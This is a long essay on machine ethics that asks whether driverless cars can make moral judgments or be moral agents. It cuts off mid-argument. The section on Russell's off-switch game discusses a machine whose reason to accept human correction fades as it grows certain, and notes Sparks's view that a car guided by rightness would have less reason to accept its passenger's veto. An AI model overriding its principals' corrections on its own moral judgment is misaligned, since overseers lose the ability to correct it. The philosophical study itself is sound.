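# Machines as rational moral agents, and what this requires of autonomous vehicles

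## What do "moral agent" and "reasoning about morality" mean for a machine that drives?

Machine ethics studies whether machines can make moral decisions and how engineers might build machines that make them well. Its most discussed case is the autonomous vehicle, a road vehicle whose software does all the driving in the conditions its makers designed it for. Such vehicles already carry paying passengers in American and Chinese cities. They raise old philosophical questions about what it takes to judge that an act is right and what makes a being answerable for what it does.

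A driverless car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while a lorry approaches in the opposite lane. The car can squeeze past now and leave the cyclist a metre of room, pass wide with its wheels over the centre line and close to the lorry, or hang back for a few seconds and make its passenger wait. In most such cases nobody gets hurt, and a practised human driver would choose without noticing there was a choice. Still, each option divides the danger differently among the cyclist, the lorry driver and the passenger, and a person who passed too close to a cyclist to save six seconds would have done something wrong. When the car's software picks one of these manoeuvres, is the car making a moral decision?

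### How the vehicle chooses a manoeuvre

Developers build their systems differently, but the textbook design runs perception, prediction and planning in sequence. Perception software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to build a model of the scene, which might include a cyclist travelling at 18 km/h and a lorry 90 metres away. Prediction software then estimates where each road user may go over the next few seconds and how likely each path is. The cyclist will probably hold her line, but she might swerve round a drain cover. Planning software generates many candidate paths for the car, scores them and sends the best one to the steering and brakes. The loop repeats several times a second, so the "decision" to overtake is a series of small decisions, any of which can reverse the one before.

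The scoring is where the interest lies. In many designs the planner uses a cost function, a formula that adds up everything the engineers want the car to avoid, and it picks the path with the lowest total. A toy version for the cyclist case would be:

cost = (weight × chance of hitting the cyclist) + (weight × chance of hitting the lorry) + (weight × seconds of delay)

Real planners have many more terms, for comfort, lane position and traffic law, and some hard limits that they can't break however much doing so would improve the other terms. But the simplified version is enough to show how planning works. The numbers below are invented, and the chances are given in collisions per million such encounters.

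| Manoeuvre | Hits cyclist | Hits lorry | Delay (s) | Cost, all weights 1 | Cost, delay weight 10 | Cost, delay weight 10 and lorry weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass now, narrow | 40 | 5 | 0 | 45 | 45 | **50** |
| Pass now, wide | 10 | 30 | 0 | **40** | **40** | 70 |
| Wait behind | 2 | 1 | 6 | **9** | 63 | 64 |

With every weight at 1, the car waits, at a cost of 9. If the engineers raise the weight on delay to 10, the car passes wide. If they then double the weight on hitting the lorry, because such a crash would probably kill the passenger, the car passes narrow, and the cyclist faces four times the risk of the wide pass. Nothing in the arithmetic shows that this last change is a moral one, and the engineer who makes it may see it as a routine improvement in passenger safety.

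The alternative to a written formula is a learned policy, a neural network trained on recorded human driving, or on simulated driving with rewards for good results, to choose a path based on the scene. Nobody writes down how to weigh a cyclist's safety against a passenger's time, so engineers have to test the finished system to find out what trade-off it learned. Many developers combine the two approaches, for instance by letting a network propose paths and using written rules to reject some of them.

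*Engineering Moral Machines*, a report by Fisher, List and colleagues on a 2016 seminar of philosophers and computer scientists, draws a parallel distinction for machine morality in general. Designers can write moral norms down and check the machine's actions against them, or they can train the machine on examples labeled with the right judgment. With written norms, engineers can, in principle, prove that the reasoning works as intended, but nobody has a complete formal statement of common-sense morality to write down. Training doesn't require one, but the trained machine may be unable to explain why its choice was moral.

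### Reasons, agents and two kinds of autonomy

A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an act. When a driver passes a cyclist, the fact that the cyclist could be badly hurt is a reason to give her room, and the fact that the passenger is late is a weaker reason to hurry. These facts count whether or not anyone notices them, so a driver can act in line with a reason without acting *for* it. A driver who swings wide because the cyclist is vulnerable acts for that reason, while one who swings wide because he is reaching for his phone only happens to act in line with it.

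The planner in the table gives the cyclist room because a number representing her risk is high, so its choice is not luck. But people disagree about whether responding to that number amounts to responding to her vulnerability. This disagreement motivates a distinction between moral performance, which is producing morally fitting outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them fitting. Similarly, Fisher and colleagues point out that rival moral theories can recommend the same act and give different accounts of why it is right. Fisher and colleagues leave open whether a machine has to get only the act right or the reason as well.

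A moral judgment is a judgment that something is right, wrong, good or bad, such as "It would be wrong to pass her this close." "There is a metre and a half of clearance" is an estimate of distance, though it may have moral consequences. Reasoning about morality means reaching moral judgments by weighing the considerations on each side, and being able to ask whether one has given them the right weight.

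A moral agent is a being that can act on moral considerations and whose acts others can judge right or wrong. Theories differ on what else agency requires. A moral patient is a being that one can wrong. A cyclist is both, while a baby in the back seat is only a patient because it cannot wrong anyone. The car, if it is either, would be the stranger case of an agent that is not a patient, so its owner could scrap it without wronging it.

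Engineers and philosophers use the word "autonomous" differently. In engineering, autonomy means independence, or operating without human control. In philosophy, it means self-government, or acting on reasons that one can assess and endorse, and a tradition going back to Kant ties moral agency to it. "Autonomous vehicle" uses only the engineering sense. A car can cross Phoenix with nobody at the wheel and have no means of assessing whether it gives too much weight to delay. Such a system is a rule-follower. It applies the rules that its makers wrote or trained into it, and it cannot assess whether they are right or whether they fit the case. Driving more miles without a human makes a vehicle more independent but no more self-governing, and much loose talk about "autonomous" machines comes from confusing the two.

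### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, made the best-known attempt to define something between a moral agent and a rule-follower. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts with the least demanding kind, the ethical-impact agent, whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. His example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Every car meets this definition. A robotaxi does good when it takes a drunk man home and harm when it blocks an ambulance.

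An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. The engineers do the moral thinking beforehand, and the machine applies their conclusions. Moor mentions cockpit alarms and cash machines. Clear examples on the road are automatic emergency braking and a planner that keeps a fixed minimum gap from cyclists.

Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor describes them as acting *from* ethics and not merely according to it. A car of this kind would recognize that the cyclist is a wobbling child, that the law permits the pass and that the passenger is on her way to hospital. It would then work out what it should do, even if no engineer had thought of that combination.

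A full ethical agent can do that too, and it also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (states of mind that are *about* things). Moor's example is a normal adult human. The only examples among vehicles are fictional, such as KITT, the talking car in the 1980s television series *Knight Rider*.

Moor thought that builders should aim for explicit agents, because he considered implicit agency insufficient and full agency unrealistic. When others objected that ethics needs consciousness or free will, he replied that a chess program plays well without either. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because ethics has no rule like the one that settles who won a chess game. Moor partly conceded this. He noted that people often disagree about ethics, so he preferred to test a machine by the justifications it gives rather than by how often it agrees with us. That test is sensible for a person,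 but with a machine one would also want to know whether the justification had anything to do with the decision.

The distinction that matters for vehicles is between implicit and explicit agents, and it is blurry. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the essay, Moor (2007) allowed that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree. He also said that an explicit agent has general principles "or at least act[s] as if it had" them, a qualification missing from the same passage in the later version. If acting as if it had principles is enough, then a planner that balances a cyclist against a lorry in situations nobody foresaw is some way towards being an explicit ethical agent. If the machine has to treat the cyclist's risk *as* something that counts morally, the planner is not even partly one. The stricter reading fits better with Moor's phrase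 about acting from ethics. On that reading, a car that chooses in the way described above is an implicit ethical agent with a very large repertoire.

Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. This seems right about the watch, since getting to the meeting is something its owner does. It is harder to say of a driverless car, which senses its surroundings, selects among options and moves accordingly, with nobody at the controls. That makes the car an agent in the thin sense that computer scientists use, but showing that it is a *moral* agent would take a further argument.

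### Driverless services in late 2026

Moor thought the most serious objection to ethical robots was that computers lack common-sense knowledge, not that they lack consciousness or free will. He saw robotic cars, which could already cross deserts and manage some city streets, as a sign that machines were improving, and there is now much more evidence from automated driving.

The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its public safety page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo counts nine crashes that injured a cyclist over that distance, 86% fewer than the 65 predicted by its benchmark for human drivers. It reports an 82% reduction for injury crashes of all kinds. These are the company's own calculations, based on crash reports it must file with the federal regulator. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and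 Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison between human and automated driving exists, but the gap is big even with a generous discount.

Waymo operated in 15 US cities at the start of November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Citing state data, Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September. Waymo has also announced plans for London, Munich and Singapore. Its main Chinese counterpart, Baidu's Apollo Go, covered 30 cities, some of them test sites, and had driven more than 390 million autonomous kilometres by the end of October, according to Baidu's third-quarter results as reported by 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*. That total is not limited to driverless trips, so it cannot be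 compared directly with Waymo's figure.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone in the Bay Area, and the next day another tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market, according to ABC News's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The company said that the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that Waymo issued two federal safety recalls days later, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control. The recalls covered all 4,488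 of its driverless vehicles, and the faults Rivers (2026) lists in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* include a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, maintained that the data still show these vehicles to be safer than human drivers. But he said in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the roadway and yet, many times, "it can't understand context". This is close to Moor's worry about common sense. A police officer's raised hand is a reason to stop even at a green light, and people see this because they know what police officers are for. A car can recognize this only if an engineer anticipated the case or its training included enough examples. The comparison of nine crashes against 65 still stands, but a crash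 rate is evidence of average performance over millions of miles in which the usual rules mostly fit, and it doesn't show whether the vehicle has any grasp of why the rules are there.

### Three questions to keep apart

Whether a machine can reason about morality is a question about its judgment and does not depend on whether it moves. Moor allowed for a computer that serves purely as an ethical adviser. Such a system might correctly work out that the car should hang back, and explain why, without controlling the car. The Waymo record is little evidence of moral reasoning, because a car can treat cyclists very well without forming any judgment about what it owes them.

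A machine that reasoned well about morality would not automatically be a moral agent. A machine that gives moral advice might produce excellent arguments but have no stake in them, and no ability to act on them or to reject the aims its makers gave it. People who agree about what a machine can work out may still disagree about whether it is a moral agent, because they disagree about what agency requires.

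Somebody has to set the weights in a cost function and supply the right answers for a training set, and Fisher and colleagues observe that even moral philosophers disagree about those answers. One obvious option is to ask the public. Researchers have done this on a huge scale, most famously with the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable crash. Engineers could use the results even if no machine ever reasoned about anything, since they can copy them into a planner as easily as any other number. But if nine respondents in ten said the car should squeeze past the cyclist to save its passenger six seconds, that would be a fact about the respondents, and it would still be an open question whether it gave the car, or the engineers who set its weights, any reason to do it.

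## Can a machine make a moral judgment of its own?

In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Jacob Sparks, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, treats the ability to ask "But would it be right?" and to act on the answer as the core of moral judgment. One can sensibly ask this question about what a survey majority wants, what the passenger wants, the traffic code or the planner's cost function. Sparks's account gives an unusually definite test of whether a machine can make moral judgments.

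### Belief, desire and reflective distance

Sparks uses "moral judgment" in the strict sense, which excludes judgments that merely have moral consequences. He finds both the form and the content of moral judgments puzzling.

Moral judgments are puzzling in form because they don't fit the usual division of mental states into beliefs and desires. A belief is supposed to match the world. If a driver believes that the lorry is 90 metres away and it is really 60, his belief is wrong and he should change it. But if he wants to be home by six and arrives at half past, nothing is wrong with his desire. The judgment that a close pass would be wrong resembles a belief, because he can be mistaken about it and tries not to be. It also resembles a desire, because it tends to deter him. Moral judgments therefore seem to be an exception to the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, which holds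 that every action comes from a belief together with a desire and that no state can be both.

The puzzle about content is how rightness relates to ordinary facts. An act is right because of some ordinary fact about it, such as that it keeps a promise or relieves someone's pain. But "right" cannot simply mean "keeps a promise", since people sometimes discover that keeping a promise would be wrong. So rightness seems to depend on ordinary facts but also to be something more than them.

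Philosophers have offered many solutions, but Sparks doesn't choose among them because he is more interested in what the two oddities make possible. "Right" never means the same as any other description of an act, so someone who has the concept can question every description under which she acts. Because the answer also motivates her, her questioning can change what she does. Sparks calls the resulting gap between a person and her own motives "reflective distance". A driver who thinks hard and reaches the wrong conclusion has still made a moral judgment. A good outcome isn't enough, since a crash barrier can save a life without judging anything.

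### Why applying a moral theory is not enough

Suppose engineers build a planner that always picks the manoeuvre with the greatest total welfare, as utilitarians recommend. Someone asks it whether it is right to endanger one cyclist so that ten thousand passengers can each save six seconds. The planner can add up the welfare on each side. But if it uses "right" only as a label for the biggest total, then "Is the biggest total right?" means "Is the biggest total the biggest total?" The planner can't ask, as a troubled human would, whether the option with the biggest total is really right. Sparks objects in the same way to a machine that checks acts against a list of duties, or one that checks whether everyone could act on the same principle. He allows that one of these theories may be correct. A machine that applied it would behave well, but on his view it still wouldn't have judged that anything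 was right.

Convinced utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham also apply a theory, but they can still make moral judgments by Sparks's test. Bentham argued for his theory against people who rejected it, which he could do only because he and they meant the same thing by "right". A sufficiently horrible implication might have led him to give it up. The planner fails the test because its theory is fixed as the meaning of its moral words. A machine that treated utilitarianism as a revisable answer to the question of what is right could pass.

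If rightness is welfare, a planner built to maximise welfare tracks rightness, but it still isn't judging what is right. Philosophers often point out that two things can be identical even when we can sensibly ask whether they are. People could once wonder whether water was H₂O, and it was H₂O all along. Rightness may be welfare in the same way. But chemists found out what water was by investigating it, and an instrument with "water = H₂O" written into it could not have taken part in that investigation.

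Engineers can also skip the theory and train a system on people's moral verdicts, as researchers did with Delphi. Such a system predicts whether people would call an act wrong, which is different from judging whether the act is wrong. Sparks adds that this approach could fix morality at one time and place. A system trained on respectable opinion in Virginia in 1800 would have classed slavery as acceptable, and more training on the same opinion would only have increased its confidence. Children also learn by copying verdicts, but many later challenge their parents' verdicts, so learning by imitation can't by itself disqualify a machine. The question is whether the machine can do anything besides imitate after training.

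### Looking for the judgment in a machine that learns from reward

Sparks then looks for moral judgment in reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward function, written *R*(*s*, *a*), gives a number for taking action *a* in state *s*. Many researchers accept the "reward hypothesis", that one can represent any goal as maximising some reward. If they are correct and acting morally is a goal, some learner of this kind should make moral judgments. Sparks asks where in the mathematics the judgment would be.

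An agent that learns from a reward function doesn't judge whether the reward is worth pursuing. The function is objective in the sense that the agent doesn't choose it, and it shapes everything the agent learns to do. If designers give a driving agent a point for each second it saves, the agent learns to save seconds without considering whether doing so is worth a cyclist's safety.

Many agents also learn a value function, which predicts the reward still to come:

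*V*(*s*) = expected value of *R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …

Here *R*₀, *R*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A car waiting behind a cyclist might receive −1 at each of three steps and then +10 on the fourth. With γ at 0.9, the value of its position is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29, or about 4.6, so waiting is worthwhile even though the reward is negative at every step of the wait.

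The value function matches Sparks's description of moral judgment surprisingly well. It is like a belief because it is a prediction that experience can correct, and like a desire because it steers the agent. But it still falls short of moral judgment, because revising it makes the agent better at predicting reward without ever leading the agent to reject that reward. Similarly, a gambler can become very good at predicting his winnings without asking whether he should gamble.

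This argument has a gap. Designers use the reward during training, but the finished network may contain no representation of it. The network acts on the dispositions it acquired in training, and the mathematics of reward doesn't rule out that these include some capacity to question goals. So Sparks has shown that reward and value are not moral judgments, and that anyone who says a trained system makes moral judgments has to point to something else inside it. He claims no more than this, and says he sees no reason to think machines that make such judgments are impossible.

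He also raises a difficulty about actions. A program treats a given chess move as the same action every time, but when a person makes that move, it could be a blunder, a kindness to a child or the bait in a hustle. Likewise, "hold 18 km/h behind the cyclist" might describe patience or intimidation. Moral judgments are about acts under richer descriptions like these, which depend on what the agent knows and intends. Reinforcement learning usually has no way to represent these descriptions.

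### Russell's machine that doesn't know what we want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a design that comes closer. He starts from what he calls the King Midas problem. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he lost his food and his daughter as a result. Any fixed objective can go wrong in this way, because people can't state everything they care about. Russell therefore wants machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them by watching people.

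Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, explain that Russell supports the design with a game called The Off Switch. In an invented example, a car can overtake at once, abandon the manoeuvre (worth 0), or propose it and let its passenger veto it. She might welcome overtaking (worth +10 to her) or hate it (−10).

| Car's confidence that she would welcome it | Overtake at once | Abandon | Propose and allow a veto | Gain from asking |
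|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If a car is 60% confident that overtaking would be good (worth 10) rather than bad (worth −10), overtaking at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the car asks its user first, she will stop it only if overtaking would be bad, so the −10 becomes 0 and the expected value rises to 6. A machine in this position has a reason of its own to let people correct it or switch it off, provided that they know what they want. This reason weakens as the machine learns what they want, and disappears once it is certain.

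Russell admits that a machine might become certain of what people want after enough observation. Sparks thinks the design falls short here, because a machine that knew exactly what people wanted should still be able to consider whether it would be right to give it to them. The problem exists even before the machine is certain. All of the car's doubt is about what the passenger wants, so the car learns about her wishes from her veto but learns nothing about what it owes the cyclist.

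Russell would answer that the cyclist has preferences too, and that a machine serving everyone has to count them. He says that satisfying people who enjoy the suffering of others frustrates their victims, so their preferences count for less. This deals with the ordinary case, since the cyclist's wish to stay alive should easily outweigh one passenger's six seconds. But even discounted preferences can add up across many people. If hurting the cyclist costs her 100 units and gives ten thousand spectators 0.02 units of pleasure each, the total favours hurting her by 200 to 100. Sparks holds that evil preferences should count for nothing even if everybody has them. He points out that majorities once preferred to keep people in subservient roles because of their race or gender, and he thinks our treatment of animals is a present-day case.

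A defender of Russell could propose that the machine learn what people *would* want if they were well informed and had thought it over. That would be a big improvement. One could still ask whether those wishes were right, though the question would matter less often. But the machine might have to do much of the moral thinking itself to predict what people would conclude, and it would then be close to what Sparks is asking for.

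Wright and Sparks call the role of uncertainty in Russell's account "ad hoc". They want machines that respond to normative reasons for having one goal rather than another. Such a machine would stay uncertain because anyone who asks what is worth doing can be wrong, and no amount of observing people would settle the question. They don't require self-government in Kant's sense, which they think machines may never have. Neither work explains how to build such a machine. Sparks leaves open whether a probability distribution over reward functions could represent this kind of doubt, what would keep the doubt from disappearing, and how a machine should act in the meantime.

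The proposal also has a drawback. Russell's car defers to its passenger because she is the authority on what she wants. A car that cared about what is right would have much less reason to accept her veto, since she isn't the authority on that. Sparks recognises that some people would rather not give machines this freedom, and their reluctance is understandable.

### Does moral understanding require feeling?

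Sparks treats moral judgment as a hard design problem, but other philosophers think machines lack something that no design will supply. In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) identifies this as sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. The title refers to the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as a human does but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends as humans do, without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz argues that such a creature could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms are already moral zombies of a limited sort.

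Véliz argues that moral agents act for moral reasons, that only a being that values things can do so, and that only a being that feels can value anything. She imagines a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy groceries. She says the person's aching arms are an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no idea what aching arms feel like and no desire to relieve them. For a machine that feels nothing, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps ranked by numbers, which fairly describes the weights in a cost function. Véliz concludes that the explicit ethical agent Moor hoped engineers would build cannot exist as a separate category, because anything able to recognise and resolve ethical problems would already be a full ethical agent, with feelings.

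But many of her examples support a different conclusion. She points out that an algorithm that finds poor people for worthless colleges to recruit can't wonder whether this is wrong and quit, and that a self-driving car can't wake up wanting a day in the countryside and disobey its owner. These machines lack control over their goals, which is Sparks's complaint. Like a dog on a lead, they would lack it even if they could feel. To show that moral judgment requires feeling, she would need an example of a machine that can question its goals but still can't make a moral judgment because it feels nothing.

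In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Jen Semler (2025) imagines philosophers and engineers building a robot with every capacity they can give it except consciousness, and asks what the robot would be unable to do.

She first considers whether the robot could act intentionally, which would require beliefs, desires and intentions. There is nothing it feels like to believe that Switzerland is a country, and someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing. The possibility of desire without feeling matters because Véliz relies on Hume's claim that beliefs can't move us to act without passions. But many present-day followers of Hume define a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. On that definition, the robot could want a stranger to be well off and help him for that reason.

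The robot would also need moral concepts, and the difficult one is pain. Semler grants that it would not know what pain feels like. But it could know that those in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do, and she thinks this is enough to know one's obligations. The robot would have to treat such facts as reasons and decide differently if the facts were different. Véliz says that an agent must *feel* the pull of a reason in order to respond to it. Semler replies that humans usually do feel it, but that this does not make the feeling necessary. People sometimes do the right thing even when their feelings pull the other way.

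Semler and Véliz disagree most about what moral understanding requires. Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but new case. The list does not include feeling. Véliz thinks understanding needs some experience of pleasure and pain as a basis, though not of every kind, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler doubts that this limited experience contributes much, because people know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without having any idea what its suffering is like.

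The octopus example doesn't quite settle the question. Everyone who makes that judgment has been hurt at some time, and perhaps they know what they are extending to the octopus only because of that. People born unable to feel physical pain can be good moral agents, but they don't settle it either, because they still know grief and fear. Semler concedes the point and calls her claim partly speculative, because no one has met a being that understood morality but had no experiences. She argues that her opponents must now explain why a little experience makes the difference. Véliz's supporters could say that a being for which nothing ever went well or badly might always use the word "bad" correctly without grasping why anyone minds. That seems to me to restate the intuition rather than prove it, but Semler has no proof either. Today's cars are also far less capable than her robot. If she is right,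 they aren't moral agents because they lack the capacities on her list, and giving them feelings wouldn't be enough.

Véliz also makes the practical argument that if people start blaming algorithms, the companies that build them will escape blame and become reckless. The risk is real and gives us a reason to be careful about what we say, but it doesn't affect what a machine can understand. Blaming one agent also doesn't excuse another, just as a court can convict both an attacker and the person who paid him.

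### Praise, blame and the capacity for shame

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Kenneth Einar Himma reaches a similar conclusion by starting from accountability. He describes a widely held view that a moral agent must be able to choose freely and must know right from wrong. Choosing freely requires at least being the direct cause of what one does, so a man helpless with rage because someone injected him with a drug has not chosen freely. Knowing right from wrong means having moral concepts, grasping basic principles such as the wrongness of harming people for no good reason, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases.

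Himma admits that neither condition mentions consciousness, though he thinks both presuppose it. As written, the conditions don't obviously exclude machines. A driverless car's own software directly causes it to brake, and a machine might learn to apply principles to clear cases without feeling anything. Himma's argument for requiring consciousness therefore depends mostly on his further claim that it is irrational to praise or punish anything that can't feel pride or shame.

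This is plainly true of some kinds of praise and punishment. Locking a car in a garage for a month would not teach it anything or cause it any hardship. But an agent can do wrong even when punishing it would be pointless. A man who commits a murder and dies the same night is still to blame, though nobody can make him ashamed. Himma could correctly answer that the murderer was *capable* of shame when he acted, so the example doesn't refute Himma's view. Semler would say that her robot deserves credit for helping a stranger because it was right, even if praise would have no effect on the robot. She accepts that this won't persuade philosophers who think that responsibility consists in being a proper target of emotions such as resentment. Those philosophers should side with Himma, but anyone who ties responsibility to recognising and acting on moral reasons has no obvious need to.

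Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that we face serious difficulties whether or not a machine that makes moral decisions is conscious. Without consciousness, it may lack capacities, such as empathy, that moral decisions depend on. But a machine with these capacities might have moral standing, as a car that could suffer would, and its makers would then have to justify creating it to do their bidding.

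### Sparrow on having a life at stake

Robert Sparrow (2021), drawing on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that the builders of moral machines have misunderstood what ethics is. He illustrates this with a story. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma. With aggressive treatment he would probably live another ten years in reduced health, but if the doctors stop treating him, his organs could save three people. Adam can't decide, so he downloads an app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethics experts would give. He does what it recommends and sleeps soundly.

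Most readers will feel that Adam has done something badly wrong, whatever the app told him. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who has his car repaired as a mechanic advises. Nobody thinks less of either man for this. Sparrow's explanation is that a sum is the same problem for everybody, so anyone competent can solve it for Brian, while Adam's dilemma is his own. If it goes badly, he will feel remorse for his own decision, not for the app's calculations. Sparrow still thinks that Adam can get it wrong, and that he can't make his choice right just by approving of it.

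Sparrow argues that the moral advice worth having comes from people whose lives give their words weight, which is why a remark can be profound from someone who has suffered and banal on a tea towel. Sparrow concludes that a machine can't have moral authority because it has no such life behind its words. In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Dane Leigh Gogoshin (2023) answers with a story of her own. Her Adam has an AI companion, Hal, that has observed him for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is running out of time and about to toss a coin, and no human knows him better than Hal does. Gogoshin argues that we don't condemn Adam for letting Hal help, and that he is still responsible for the decision. She also says that she might read a tea towel, think about its message and decide that it was right.

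Gogoshin is persuasive about advice, but the example of Hal doesn't bring machines any closer to moral judgment. Hal tells Adam which choice would fit Adam's values, so it is predicting the verdicts of one person who has been studied very closely. Gogoshin grants that Hal may have no values of its own. Sparrow accepts that a sound theoretical point about ethics is worth the same whoever makes it. His remarks on authority therefore give Adam a reason not to defer to a machine, but they leave open whether the machine could reason well.

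His other conclusion is that a machine's choices are not decisions *for it*, because it can't feel remorse. We would have to be able to imagine guilt blighting its life or forgiveness transforming it, and for that it would need something like a human face and body, since otherwise nobody could tell real remorse from a display. Gogoshin replies that humans may depend on remorse to learn and to stay decent, but another kind of agent might notice what matters morally and act on it without remorse. She adds that people mostly do wrong out of weakness, selfishness or inattention rather than ignorance, and a machine might well be less prone to such failings.

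That explains what remorse is for, but Sparrow's point is about what remorse shows. After a car hits a cyclist, engineers can change a weight so that such collisions happen less often, but that change doesn't amount to the car's recognizing that it wronged that particular cyclist. If moral agency includes the ability to recognize this, Sparrow has a strong case against machines as moral agents. His case against machines as moral judges is weaker, because people constantly judge acts in which they have no stake, including those of strangers and the long dead. A historian who concludes that a massacre was wrong has made a moral judgment without having to decide what to do.

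### Floridi and Sanders on morality without a mind

All of these writers look for moral agency in something inside the agent. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose to leave the inside out. They start from the fact that any description of a system picks out some features and ignores others, and they call such a choice a level of abstraction. At a given level, something is an agent if it meets three conditions:

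- It is interactive, meaning that it changes state in response to stimuli.
- It is autonomous, meaning that it can change state without a stimulus.
- It is adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi and Sanders then define morality as a threshold on the features observable at the chosen level. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is 1.5 metres of room for cyclists, a car that always leaves at least that much is morally good, and one that leaves 1.4 metres even once is evil. They call this "mind-less morality" because it doesn't require free will, mental states or responsibility. They acknowledge that its main drawback is having to count artificial agents as moral agents.

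Véliz objects that tornadoes also operate without human help. This is a good objection to treating independence alone as evidence of agency, but a tornado can't revise its own rules, so it doesn't meet the third condition. Her argument about responsibility is stronger. For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is accountable for a harm if it was the source of it, and responsible only if it also had the right intentions. Véliz thinks that an agent nobody can hold responsible is not a *moral* agent, because identifying a moral agent already means identifying someone to praise or blame. Neither side can settle this by appealing to the meaning of the term. Floridi and Sanders's notion is useful for tracing harm to a piece of software, but it covers much less than most people mean by moral agency.

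The account also covers less than moral judgment. A person chose the limit of a metre and a half. The car can keep to that limit perfectly but has no means of judging whether it is too small for a child on a windy day. Under the account, the car's conduct is good or evil relative to the limit, but the account doesn't cover where the limit should be, which is what a moral judgment would be about.

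In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, DeBaets (2014) tries to add what is missing without appealing to consciousness. She requires a body, the ability to learn, empathy and a non-accidental aim at the good. In her view, a robot that breaks down when its rules conflict is a slave to its programming, while one that rewrites its rules as it learns could begin to develop something like virtue. This is close to what Sparks wants, at least if the robot can also revise its picture of the good. But her concept of empathy is less demanding than Véliz's. It requires some grasp that others have needs and beliefs of their own, but a robot could get the evidence for this from sensors that read posture and tone of voice, and it need not share anyone's distress.

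Whether an agent counts as adaptable also depends heavily on where one draws its boundary. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's own levels of abstraction to show differences between computers and human moral agents, and asks whether a program could change itself so much that its designer was no longer responsible for it. *Agents Without Agency* (2025), by Timaite and Castelle, disputes the assumption that agency belongs purely to an individual. Robotaxis give this doubt some support. To a passenger who rides every week, the car seems to learn, because it handles a junction better in June than it did in March. To the engineers, the car followed fixed rules in both months, and they changed the rules in between. After Waymo's November recalls, too, the company had to change how its cars respond to closed lanes and police hand signals. The system that adapts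 in these cases includes people, and they are the ones who can ask whether the new rules are right.

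## What makes a moral reasoner an agent rather than a rule-follower?

Acting in line with a reason is different from acting for it, and Immanuel Kant gave the classic account of the difference in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He describes a shopkeeper who charges a child the same fair price as everyone else because cheating would be bad for business. The shopkeeper acts in line with the principle of honesty but not because of it, and he might well start cheating if cheating became profitable.

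Kant also thought that everything in nature behaves according to laws, but that only a rational being acts according to its *idea* of a law. A stone falls according to the law of gravity without having any idea of it. The shopkeeper, by contrast, has a reason for his prices, could tell us what it is, and would change his prices if the reason no longer held. So a well-behaved car could fall short of moral agency either by acting for the wrong reasons, like the shopkeeper, or by not acting for reasons at all, like the stone.

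### Purves, Jenkins and Strawser on codes and reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two objections to autonomous weapons. They wanted objections that no improvement in engineering could remove, and they hoped to find ones that wouldn't count equally against driverless cars. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out their objection about codes as a short argument:

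1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

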